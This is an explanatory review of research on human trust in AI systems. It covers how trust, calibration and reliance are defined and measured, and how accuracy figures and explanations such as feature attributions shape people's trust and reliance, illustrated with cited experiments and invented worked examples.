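# What makes people trust AI systems: accuracy, experience, transparency and the limits of explanation

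## What do "trust", "transparency" and "explanation" mean for an AI system?

Research on trust in artificial intelligence (AI) asks when people are willing to depend on AI systems, and whether that willingness is well placed. Psychologists, computer scientists, philosophers and doctors study systems ranging from image classifiers to chatbots and tools that warn hospital staff about a deteriorating patient. The field grew out of older work on automation such as autopilots and factory controllers, where researchers worried that people sometimes follow a machine that is failing and sometimes refuse one that works. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected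 automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Four things might bring people's trust closer to how trustworthy a system is: its accuracy, their experience of it, openness about its design and testing, and explanations of its outputs. Designers have placed particular hope in explanations. To judge whether that hope is justified, we need to be clear about what "trust" means, because researchers have used the word for a belief, an attitude, an intention and an action.

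### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The most common definition of trust in psychology comes from the study of workplaces. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as one party's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party has something to lose, expects the second to do something important, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control what happens. The definition also separates being willing to take a risk from taking it. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a manager would punish any betrayal, and to an onlooker this would look like trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Employees can predict that a certain boss will always punish whoever brings bad news, but this makes them unwilling to bring it.

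Lee and See applied the idea to machines. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or an automated system. In their account, beliefs about a system shape an attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if nothing gets in the way. Trust is the attitude, so it comes slightly earlier in this sequence than it does for Mayer and colleagues. More importantly, both accounts treat trust as a state of mind, a readiness to depend on something under uncertainty, which a person can have without acting on it.

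A system's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, such as accuracy, whether or not anyone perceives them. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) stress that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program people's trust in it, because people infer trustworthiness from whatever cues they notice. Reliance refers to whether a person follows, adjusts or rejects the system's output.

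A system's trustworthiness, people's trust in it and their use of it do not always match. Suppose a navigation app's routes are right nearly every time, so it is trustworthy. One driver does not trust it because it once sent her to a closed bridge, but she follows every turn because she is late and in a town she does not know. Her brother trusts the app but leaves it off because typing in the address takes longer than the trip. Lee and See describe his situation among operators of automation, who may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, or find the effort greater than the gain. Research on AI advice has found something like the sister's situation. Everett and colleagues cite a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. A questionnaire and a record of behaviour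 can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same person's trust.

Some philosophers hold that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. On the view that Everett and colleagues set out, real trust is a relationship between persons and depends on goodwill or on a response to commitments. A program has neither, so people can rely on it, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it. Mayer and colleagues similarly limit trust to a party whom the truster *perceives* to act with volition. Psychologists reply that people do treat AI systems as things to trust. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". This does not refute the philosophers, whose claim is about what trust is and not how people talk, but it does seem enough to make the attitude worth studying. Everett and colleagues also take seriously the objection's practical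 warning that describing software as a trustworthy agent can draw attention away from the responsibility of the people who built it.

### Calibrated trust

More trust is good only where the system is trustworthy. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance (following the system when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting it when it is right). The vocabulary is not settled. Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list appropriate, warranted and justified trust, as well as trust calibration, as keywords for their review.

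Trust can match a system's overall performance and still be wrong for individual cases. If a classifier gets 190 of 200 easy cases and 50 of 100 hard ones right, its overall accuracy is 80%. A user who has 80% confidence in every answer is right on average, but she trusts the easy answers too little and the hard ones far too much. The average is therefore of limited help to someone deciding whether to accept one answer about one patient. Lee and See would say her trust has poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust. They also require specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions of a system and shift as conditions change.

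### Where trust comes from

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*, reviewed 101 papers containing 127 experiments in which people used an automated system to reach a goal. The papers date from January 2002 to June 2013, well before the current chatbots, but the resulting scheme is still widely used. It divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the risk, the workload and the user's confidence in doing the task alone. Learned trust comes from what the person knew about the system beforehand and what they learn by using it.

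Accuracy affects trust mainly through the learned layer. An accuracy figure in a brochure shapes trust before the first use, and the errors a user sees change it afterwards. Experience affects two layers of trust. Past dealings with similar systems set the starting level of learned trust, while expertise in the task itself, such as a radiologist's skill at reading scans, affects situational trust by changing how much help the user needs. An explanation is a feature of the system's design and affects learned trust during use.

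Lee and See sort the same material by what the user has information about: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers made it). These correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, the qualities that Mayer and colleagues had found people look for in one another. Accuracy is information about performance, and an explanation is information about process. A user who sees a system succeed may infer that its method is sound, and a user who understands the method may estimate how well the system will perform. The argument for explanations depends heavily on the second inference, in which users judge an answer by how the system reached it.

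### Transparency and the kinds of explanation

Transparency means making information available about a system's purpose, data, tested accuracy, uncertainty and workings. An explanation is narrower, and gives a reason for a particular output or for the system's general behaviour. A hospital might publish where a model's training data came from and how many cases the model missed in testing, without giving doctors a reason for any particular alarm. Another hospital might give a reason for every alarm but publish no test results.

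The commonest kind of explanation in this research is feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share in moving the output. Take an invented warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives one patient a risk of 0.25. The baseline, which is the model's average score over a reference group of patients, is 0.10. The patient's high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen) adds 0.12, a fast heart rate adds 0.08, and a fairly young age takes away 0.05:

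0.10 + 0.12 + 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.25

The sum is exact and shows what moved the score away from the average. It doesn't show whether 0.25 is the right risk, because the attribution would be the same four numbers even if the score were wrong. To check the score, someone would have to follow many patients with scores near 0.25 and count how many developed sepsis. If about 25 in 100 did, the score is sound, but if 5 in 100 did, it is five times too high.

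The breakdown also can't show that a patient is an exception, so its value depends on what the reader can check it against. Suppose this patient's lactate is high because he had a seizure an hour ago, and he has no infection. Lactate still adds 0.12 to his score. A doctor who knows about the seizure can subtract the lactate term, which leaves only 0.13, but one who doesn't know may find the breakdown reassuring, because high lactate and a fast pulse are textbook signs of sepsis.

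Other kinds of explanation answer other questions. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers feature attribution, counterfactual and example-based explanations as the most prevalent types in decision support. Confidence scores and the written reasons of language models often appear in the same role. For the invented patient they might look like this:

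| Kind | Question it answers | What the doctor might see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Why this score? | Lactate +0.12, heart rate +0.08, age −0.05 |
| Counterfactual | What would have changed it? | With an average lactate, the score would have been 0.13, below the alarm threshold of 0.20 |
| Example-based | Which past cases were similar? | Four earlier patients with similar readings, and what happened to them |
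| Confidence score | How certain is the output? | A likely range for the risk, from 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Written reasons | Why, in words? | A sentence linking the raised lactate and rapid pulse to early sepsis |

For an image, a feature attribution is usually a heatmap of the regions that counted most. The counterfactual in the table follows from the attribution only because the invented model adds up its terms. If lactate mattered more when the heart was racing, someone would have to change the input and run the model again to find the counterfactual. A confidence score is a form of transparency because it gives information about uncertainty, but it doesn't give a reason for the output. Experimenters often compare it with explanations because it appears in the same place on the screen and serves a similar purpose. Written reasons are the most natural to read, but Atf and Lewis (2025) caution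 in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that the step-by-step reasoning a language model produces may not reflect what led to its answer.

Explanations of any of these kinds can be local or global. A local explanation concerns one output, like the breakdown for the sepsis patient. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example by ranking the measurements that matter most across thousands of patients. The doctor treating the patient needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system has more use for a global one.

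The second contrast is where the explanation comes from. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation. If the sepsis system were a short scoring formula, the four numbers above would be the calculation. A deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of learned weights, has no such formula, so a separate, post-hoc procedure has to examine the trained model from outside, for instance by altering the inputs and recording how the output changes. The doctor might see the same four numbers either way, but the post-hoc numbers are estimates and can misdescribe the model. Atf and Lewis note that most current methods are post-hoc and generally do not describe causal relationships. Lactate's 0.12 describes only its contribution to the score, so lowering the lactate would not necessarily make the patient safer.

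### What explanations were supposed to do

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods that produce explanations people can understand. Much of its early momentum came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military and ran an XAI programme from 2017 to 2021. DARPA's call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), explained that early AI systems reasoned with logical rules and could print a trace of their steps. Systems that learn from data worked far better, but their users could not see why they produced a given output. The programme would develop methods to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" such systems. DARPA's intended users included people such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation.

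*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) illustrated the plan with a picture of a cat. The existing system labelled it "cat" with a probability of 0.93. The future system would also report that the animal has fur, whiskers and claws, and would point to a telltale feature. A user shown beside the future system was thinking, "I know when to trust you". The programme planned to test this by comparing users who received explanations with users who did not, measuring both their task performance and their satisfaction.

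DARPA's phrase contains two claims. The first is that explanations raise trust, which Atf and Lewis describe as a commonly held assumption. DARPA warned in its call that AI systems' inability to explain their decisions would limit their effectiveness, which suggests that users hold back from what they cannot understand. The second claim, implied by the word "appropriately", is that explanations calibrate trust, so that people depend on a system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

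The claim that explanations raise trust and the claim that they calibrate it make different predictions only when the system is wrong. If the sepsis alarm is false, an explanation that merely raises trust makes the doctor more likely to treat a patient who has no infection, whereas one that calibrates trust makes her more likely to stop and check. Researchers cannot distinguish these effects if they show people only correct outputs or report only an average level of trust.

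## How do researchers measure whether people trust an AI system?

Most researchers ask people how they feel about an AI system, and many also record what people do with its advice. To tell whether trust is calibrated, researchers using either measure also need to know when the system was right.

### Questionnaires

Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) developed the most widely used trust questionnaire in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force's research laboratory. A journal version followed in 2000. They grouped words linked to trust in machines and drew 12 statements from the groups. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements are negative, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system", and seven are positive, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident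 in the system".

Two other questionnaires divide trust into parts. Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale, also from 2000, covers how reliable, competent and understandable the system seems, along with the user's faith in it and personal attachment to it. One item on faith is about believing the system's advice without being sure it is correct. The other questionnaire, published by Körber in 2018, has 19 items. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of human–robot interaction questionnaires, lists its statements, including "The system works reliably", "The system state was always clear to me" and "The developers are trustworthy". Another item, "One should be careful with unfamiliar automated systems", is about automated systems in general, so it measures what Hoff and Bashir call dispositional trust.

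The item about clarity causes a problem for research on explanations. Designers add explanations to make a system clearer, so people who receive an explanation will probably agree more strongly that the system's state was clear. Their total score then rises even if they are no more willing to depend on the system. Madsen and Gregor's items on understandability have the same effect, so researchers who use either questionnaire need to report its parts separately.

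Critics have concentrated on the scale by Jian and colleagues because so many researchers use it. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database object that the scale's developers did not report how they turned words into statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* (2019), found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This skew matters most when someone reads a score on its own and calls 5 out of 7 "high trust", and less when a researcher compares two groups who filled in the same form.

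Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on AI systems. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. One of the two systems worked well and the other failed badly. The failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the failing chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the seven positive items, the good chatbot averaged 4.57 out of 7 and the bad one 2.00, and the cars differed nearly as much (4.10 and 2.06). The scale can therefore distinguish a working system from one that gets elementary facts wrong, but the videos could not show whether it would distinguish a system that is right 80% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

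The scale did worse when the researchers examined its structure. Jian and colleagues had found that ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so many researchers reverse the five negative items and average all 12 into one score. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.70, and a model with a single trust factor fitted the answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better but still missed one of the three criteria they used. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, but acknowledge that people may misread or skip over negatively worded items, which alone can make one attitude look like two.

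Two people can get similar trust scores for very different reasons. Suppose a newcomer has little reason to trust or distrust a chatbot and answers 2 to every statement. A regular user trusts it to write poems but has caught it inventing references, and answers 6 to every statement. Once the negative items are reversed, their averages are 3.7 and 4.3, both near the middle of the scale, even though the regular user's trust may be well calibrated and the newcomer has no basis for trust.

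Many researchers do not use a tested scale in its original form. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers alter the items in more than half of publications, for instance by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence", and few check the altered version. Others write their own questions, which makes their results hard to compare with those of other studies.

A questionnaire can show that one group of users reports a more trusting attitude than another. It can't show whether that attitude is deserved, because a rating of 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of right answers. It also can't show what a person will do with the next piece of advice. But if trust is an attitude, researchers need some form of self-report, because people also follow advice they distrust.

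### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the percentage of decisions in which the user's final answer matches the system's. It overstates the system's influence, because people would often have given the same answer anyway. Suppose a doctor and an AI system read 100 scans separately and agree on 70 of them. The doctor then sees the system's answers to the other 30 and changes 12 of her own to match. Final agreement is 82%, but the advice changed only 12 decisions.

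Switching counts those changes, which make up 12% of all decisions or 40% of the disagreements. To count them, researchers have to ask participants for an answer both before and after showing the advice. This two-step procedure is now standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, most from 2023 to 2025, and found that 20 used it.

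When the answer is a number, such as a price or a dose, researchers can also measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

If someone first guesses 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 55, her weight of advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way to the advice. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely. This measure gives more detail than switching, which would record only that she changed her mind. However, it becomes erratic when the first guess is close to the advice. With a first guess of 59, advice of 60 and a final answer of 61, the weight is 2. If the first guess equals the advice, the formula divides by zero.

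The formula for weight of advice doesn't include the true value. Moving from 40 to 55 cut her error from 18 to 3 if the truth is 58, but raised it from 2 to 13 if the truth is 42. Her weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. Agreement and switching have the same limitation, so all three measures can show how much a system influences people but not whether that influence helps them.

### Separating right advice from wrong advice

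Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a two-part measure that takes account of both the truth and the person's first answer. They leave out cases in which the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell there whose judgement the person followed. In a task with two possible answers, the remaining cases are those in which the person was wrong and the advice right, and those in which the person was right and the advice wrong. Each has its own share:

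relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected after right advice ÷ all initially wrong answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all initially right answers that met wrong advice

Someone who always follows the system scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. The ideal is 1 on both, which Schemmer and colleagues treat as a theoretical goal because some of a system's errors have no pattern that a person could learn to spot.

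An invented example shows why researchers need both shares. One group of doctors gives 30 wrong answers before seeing correct advice from an AI system, and 15 correct answers before seeing wrong advice. A second group gives the same first answers to the same cases, but sees an explanation with the advice.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice (of 30) | 21 (0.70) | 24 (0.80) |
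| Right answers kept after wrong advice (of 15) | 6 (0.40) | 3 (0.20) |
| Answers changed to match the system (of 45) | 30 | 36 |
| Final answers that are right (of 45) | 27 | 27 |

With the explanation, the doctors correct three more errors and make three new ones, so they follow the system more but are no more accurate. A researcher who measured only switching would find that the explanation increased reliance, and one who measured only accuracy would find no effect. Comparing the shares of right and wrong advice the doctors follow shows that they lose their slight ability to tell the two apart. Without the explanation, they follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time. With it, they follow both 80% of the time.

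Accuracy stayed level only because of the mix of cases. If the system had been right more often, and had given correct advice in 60 of the cases where the doctors' first answer was wrong, the same change in behaviour would have corrected six more errors and introduced three new ones. The explanation would have looked helpful, even though the doctors had stopped distinguishing right advice from wrong.

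A single combined score can be misread in this way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment gave no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

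*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that the two shares moved in opposite directions, as in the table. Explanations that included examples led people to correct more errors than feature-based explanations did, but people who saw examples kept fewer right answers than people who saw no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain. The gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the loss anywhere from 1.0% to 24.6%.

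Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure in an experiment, with results more favorable to explanations. They asked 199 crowd workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier. About half the participants also saw highlights on the words that most influenced the classifier's output. The share of errors corrected was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The share of right answers kept hardly differed, at 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them.

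The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this is doubtful because participants without highlights switched to the classifier's answer almost as often when it was wrong (28% of the time) as when it was right (about 30%). They seem mostly to have kept their first answer whatever the advice was. With highlights, they switched about 31% of the time when the classifier was wrong and 39% when it was right, which suggests that people became somewhat more selective. The accuracy results also support this, since the advice raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points in the group with highlights and lowered it by 1.6 in the group without.

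The measure also has limits. Each person judged 16 reviews, which the researchers chose so that the classifier was right on exactly half, although it was right on 86% of reviews in general. This gave them enough wrong advice to study, but it means that the accuracy figures do not predict how people would do with the classifier in ordinary use. People's first answers were right only about 55% of the time, so each share rested on roughly four decisions per person. Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that people may anchor on the answer they have already given, which could explain why so few errors were corrected. The measure can show whether people change their minds in the right cases, but a doctor who sees the system's answer and the scan together may behave differently.

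Researchers do not agree on what counts as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that used the two shares and ten that looked only at whether the final decision followed wrong advice. Suppose an AI system misses ten tumours. Before seeing its advice, a doctor had found five of them and missed the other five. After seeing it, she still misses those five and drops two of the ones she had found. If every wrong final answer counts, she over-relied in seven cases out of ten, or 70%. The two-part measure leaves out the five tumours she had already missed, because the system did not change her mind about them, so she over-relied in two cases out of five, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, so 70% in one paper cannot be directly compared with 40% in another.

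### When attitude and behaviour diverge

Schemmer and colleagues also had participants rate four statements such as "I think I can trust the AI". Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so the highlights appear to have changed how people used the advice without changing how much they said they trusted the AI. Participants who reported more trust tended to follow the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They corrected slightly more errors after right advice and gave up slightly more right answers after wrong advice.

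In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) compared trust with several kinds of behaviour in a fact-checking task. They gave 208 crowd workers eight claims, each with a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized language model, and two documents the model had drawn on. For each claim, participants chose either to use the verdict or to do more research, and ticked the kinds of information they had based the decision on. At the end, they rated ten statements about the system's competence, honesty and good intentions, and about their willingness to depend on it.

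Participants with higher trust scores tended to use the explanations slightly more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents slightly less often (−0.29). A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Trust accounts for only about 7% of the differences between people in their use of explanations and about 8% in their use of documents, so trust scores were a poor predictor of how people checked the claims. It is also unclear whether trust affected how people checked the claims or the reverse. Participants rated their trust after the task, and those who read the documents may have lost trust because they found mistakes.

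The correlation between trust and following the verdict was higher, at 0.425, but Warren and colleagues also report negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each of the three groups that made up the sample. The groups had similar average trust and followed the system at similar rates, so combining them should not turn negative correlations into a positive one. One set of figures may have the wrong sign.

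Imprecise labels add to the confusion. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contains the same correlations but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". A reader could easily mistake this rating of how people felt for a record of what they did.

Raees and Papangelis conclude from their review that researchers cannot tell from ratings of trust and confidence whether people rely on a system appropriately. A person may, for example, express high trust in a system just because it agrees with her. The behavioural evidence they reviewed is also narrow. The participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies, and seven studies used simulated AI. Researchers have mostly applied behavioural measures to classification tasks with a known right answer. When a chatbot drafts a letter or a treatment plan, there may be no single right answer, and without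 one researchers cannot calculate either of Schemmer and colleagues' two shares.

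## How much does a system's accuracy affect trust in it?

People can learn how accurate a system is in two ways. They can be told its stated accuracy, which usually comes from tests on past cases, or they can see how often it gets things right in use, which is its observed accuracy. Both affect how much people trust a system and how often they follow it. However, people often follow an accurate system less than would be best for them, and they sometimes respond to accuracy figures in odd ways.

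### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with nearly 3,800 crowd workers. Each participant read descriptions of 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one of the daters would want to see the other again. After each prediction, the participant saw a machine-learning model's prediction and could switch to it. After the first 20 dates, a screen showed how many the participant and the model had each got right.

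In the first experiment, with 1,994 people, some participants read that the model's accuracy was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others read no figure. Each figure was the real accuracy of one of four models that the researchers had built and tested on 500 other daters. But all four models made the same predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment, so any difference between the groups came from the figure alone. Those predictions were right for 80% of the first 20 dates.

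Before the halfway screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than people who had read 60% or 70%, or had read nothing about its accuracy. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between people in how often they switched to the model's answer before the screen, and 1.4% after it. For ratings of trust, the share fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, though the researchers warn that much higher stakes, such as those in a doctor's decisions, might.

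The other two experiments varied the accuracy people saw. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. When it got them all right, people who had read a stated accuracy of 90% followed it more than people who had read 60%. When it got 55% right, the stated accuracy made no detectable difference. In the last experiment, 1,042 people read a stated accuracy of 50% or 90%, then saw the model score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone received the same predictions in the second half. The better the model had done in the first half, the more often people switched to its answers in the second, whichever stated accuracy they had read. The stated accuracy still made a difference in this experiment, even for people who had seen a score of 55%, perhaps because 50% and 90% are further apart than 60% and 90%.

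In these experiments, "observed accuracy" means the model's total score on each participant's own cases. Participants never learned which predictions were wrong, so seeing the score was more like reading a second accuracy figure than watching a system make a mistake. The score also can't capture any effect of when the mistakes happen.

People also seem to have given the halfway score more weight than it deserved. A model that gets 16 out of 20 dates right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 58% to 92%. The stated figure of 90% came from 500 cases, which narrows the plausible range to between 87% and 92%. If the 20 dates were typical, the stated figure was much better evidence. It would be worse only if the model were now dealing with a different kind of case from those in the test, which Yin and colleagues point out often happens outside the laboratory. They want designers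 to show how uncertain a score based on a few cases is, so that people do not abandon a good model after an unlucky start.

In Lai and Tan (2019), *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, people followed a classifier more when they were told its accuracy, even when the stated figure was low. Crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with help from a support vector machine that was right 87% of the time. Without help, they were right on 51.1% of reviews, which is about chance. Seeing the classifier's answer raised this to 61.9%, and also seeing its true accuracy raised it to 74.6%. Other groups saw false accuracy figures of 70%, 60% and 50%. People followed the classifier slightly less as the figure fell, but even those who saw 50% followed it more than people who saw no figure.

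With two possible answers, a classifier that is right 50% of the time gives no information, but participants apparently didn't realize this from the percentage alone. When the message added that the classifier was "correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed it about 10 percentage points less often, which was roughly as often as people who had read no figure. Lai and Tan take this as evidence that many people struggle to act on percentages.

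In the speed-dating experiments, a low accuracy figure gave no such boost. People who read 60% or 70% behaved much like people who read no figure. The procedure may explain the difference. The speed-dating participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the model's, while the people judging reviews saw the classifier's answer from the start. People who haven't formed their own answer may take any accuracy figure as a sign that experts have tested the system. Neither study tested this explanation.

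### Why people follow accurate systems too little

To say that people follow a system too little, we need to know how often they should follow it. Suppose a woman working alone is right 60% of the time, a system is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases with two possible answers, they will disagree on 44, and the system will be right in 32 of those. If she switches to the system's answer every time they disagree, her accuracy rises to 80%. If she switches in a random half of the disagreements, it rises only to 70%. Unless she can tell which disagreements are the system's mistakes, she should always accept its answer. If she instead tried to match its accuracy by accepting a random 80% of its answers and giving the opposite answer in the rest, she would be right only 68% of the time.

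By this standard, the speed-dating participants relied on the model far too little. Only 68 of the 1,994 people in the first experiment did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates, so nearly everyone would have gained by always following it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) point out this low reliance in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*. People who had read no accuracy figure switched to the model's prediction in about 30% of disagreements, and people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate still agreed with it on only about 80% of dates.

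Gaole He and colleagues at Delft University of Technology wanted to know whether people rely too little on accurate systems because they don't understand accuracy percentages. They asked 281 people to approve or reject ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, and another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third group read the percentage and a comparison, such as that the system was right about as often as a five-day weather forecast, or about as often as French trains are on time. The comparisons did not help people rely on the system more appropriately, even people who were less comfortable with numbers. A second experiment, in which 248 people each saw several comparisons, had the same result.

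The researchers suspect that people overestimate their own ability. In a pilot, 20 people working without advice got only 43% of the loan decisions right, which is worse than guessing, though the researchers had deliberately included misleading cases. A person who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to a system that is right 75% of the time, however well she understands the figure. The researchers did not test this idea directly and leave it to later research.

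The speed-dating data give it some support. After the halfway screen, people in all ten groups of the first experiment agreed with the model more often, even those who had read that its accuracy was 90% or 95% and had just learned that it had scored 80%. Comparing the model with its advertised accuracy should have made them trust it less. But the screen also showed people their own score, which was nearly always lower than the model's, and Yin and colleagues conclude that people mostly compared the model with themselves. They suggest letting people attempt a task alone and see their score before they start using a system.

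The exception was a model with an advertised accuracy of 90% that scored only 55%. People did not follow it significantly more, even if they had scored lower than 55% themselves. A large enough shortfall from the advertised accuracy seems to cancel the benefit of being better than the user. This analysis is also less secure than the main results, because every participant saw the halfway screen. Without a group that didn't, we can't rule out that people follow a model more in the second half of a long task because they are tired. Feedback also does not always work, since earlier research on loans and pretrial release, cited by He and colleagues, found that people could not judge their own accuracy and did not adjust their reliance to the accuracy they observed.

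### Accuracy compared with explanations

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) varied accuracy and explanations together to see which matters more. Participants labeled 15 tweets as offensive or not offensive, then labeled the same tweets again with a classifier's help. Each of the 286 valid participants saw one of three classifiers. A neural network was right 97% of the time, a simpler model 76%, and a neural network trained on reversed labels 3%.

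Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, which were either the words that had most influenced the classifier (a faithful explanation) or words picked at random. Participants then filled in Körber's 19-item questionnaire, with these average scores out of 5:

| Classifier's accuracy | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
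| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that accuracy affects trust more than explanations do, and this is clearly true across the full range of classifiers they tested. Without explanations, trust was a full point higher for the best classifier than for the worst, while explanations never changed trust by more than 0.4. But the worst classifier was wrong 97% of the time, and nobody would knowingly deploy it. Between the two classifiers that someone might use, higher accuracy raised trust by 0.4 without explanations and by only 0.1 with faithful ones. In that range, accuracy affected trust about as much as explanations did.

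Neither kind of explanation raised trust in any of the classifiers, and both lowered trust in the best one. The researchers suggest that people expect a system to reason like a person. A neural network picks up statistical patterns, so even an accurate list of the words that most influenced it can look strange. Someone who sees only its correct answers, without an explanation, has no reason to notice that it reasons differently.

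People who had seen faithful highlights reported less trust in the 97% classifier than people who had seen no explanation, but they were more easily misled by it. When the classifier was wrong, they gave up a correct label to match it 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who had seen no explanation. But a classifier this accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets, so if the nine groups were of similar size, these percentages represent roughly 11 people and 2 people. The researchers call this measure ambiguous and say it needs validating.

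With two possible labels, a classifier that is wrong 97% of the time, like the worst one here, is exactly as predictable as one that is right 97% of the time, and as useful, because the user can reverse its answers. Yet without explanations, people rated the worst classifier's predictability at 2.1 out of 5 and the best classifier's at 3.2. They seem to have judged the classifiers by accuracy, meaning how often they agreed with the labels, which was easy to check because most people can recognize an offensive tweet.

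In the experiment on hotel reviews, explanations made people follow the classifier more. Highlighting influential words without giving an accuracy figure led people to follow it about as often as telling them it was 87% accurate. They agreed with 78.7% of its answers when the highlights were genuine and 73.4% when they were random, and even the random highlights significantly increased agreement. Lai and Tan use "trust" to mean the share of answers that people followed, which is reliance. Faithful highlights also increased reliance on the best tweet classifier, at least when it was wrong. The apparent conflict with the finding that explanations lower trust is therefore mainly a difference between what people say and what they do.

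Kahr, Rooks and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology studied accuracy and explanations over a longer series of decisions. *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) introduced a legal task with a simulated AI adviser of high or low accuracy, and *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (2024) developed the task further. Participants estimated the jail sentences in 20 criminal cases, first alone and then with the AI's advice, which came with either a human-like or an abstract explanation.

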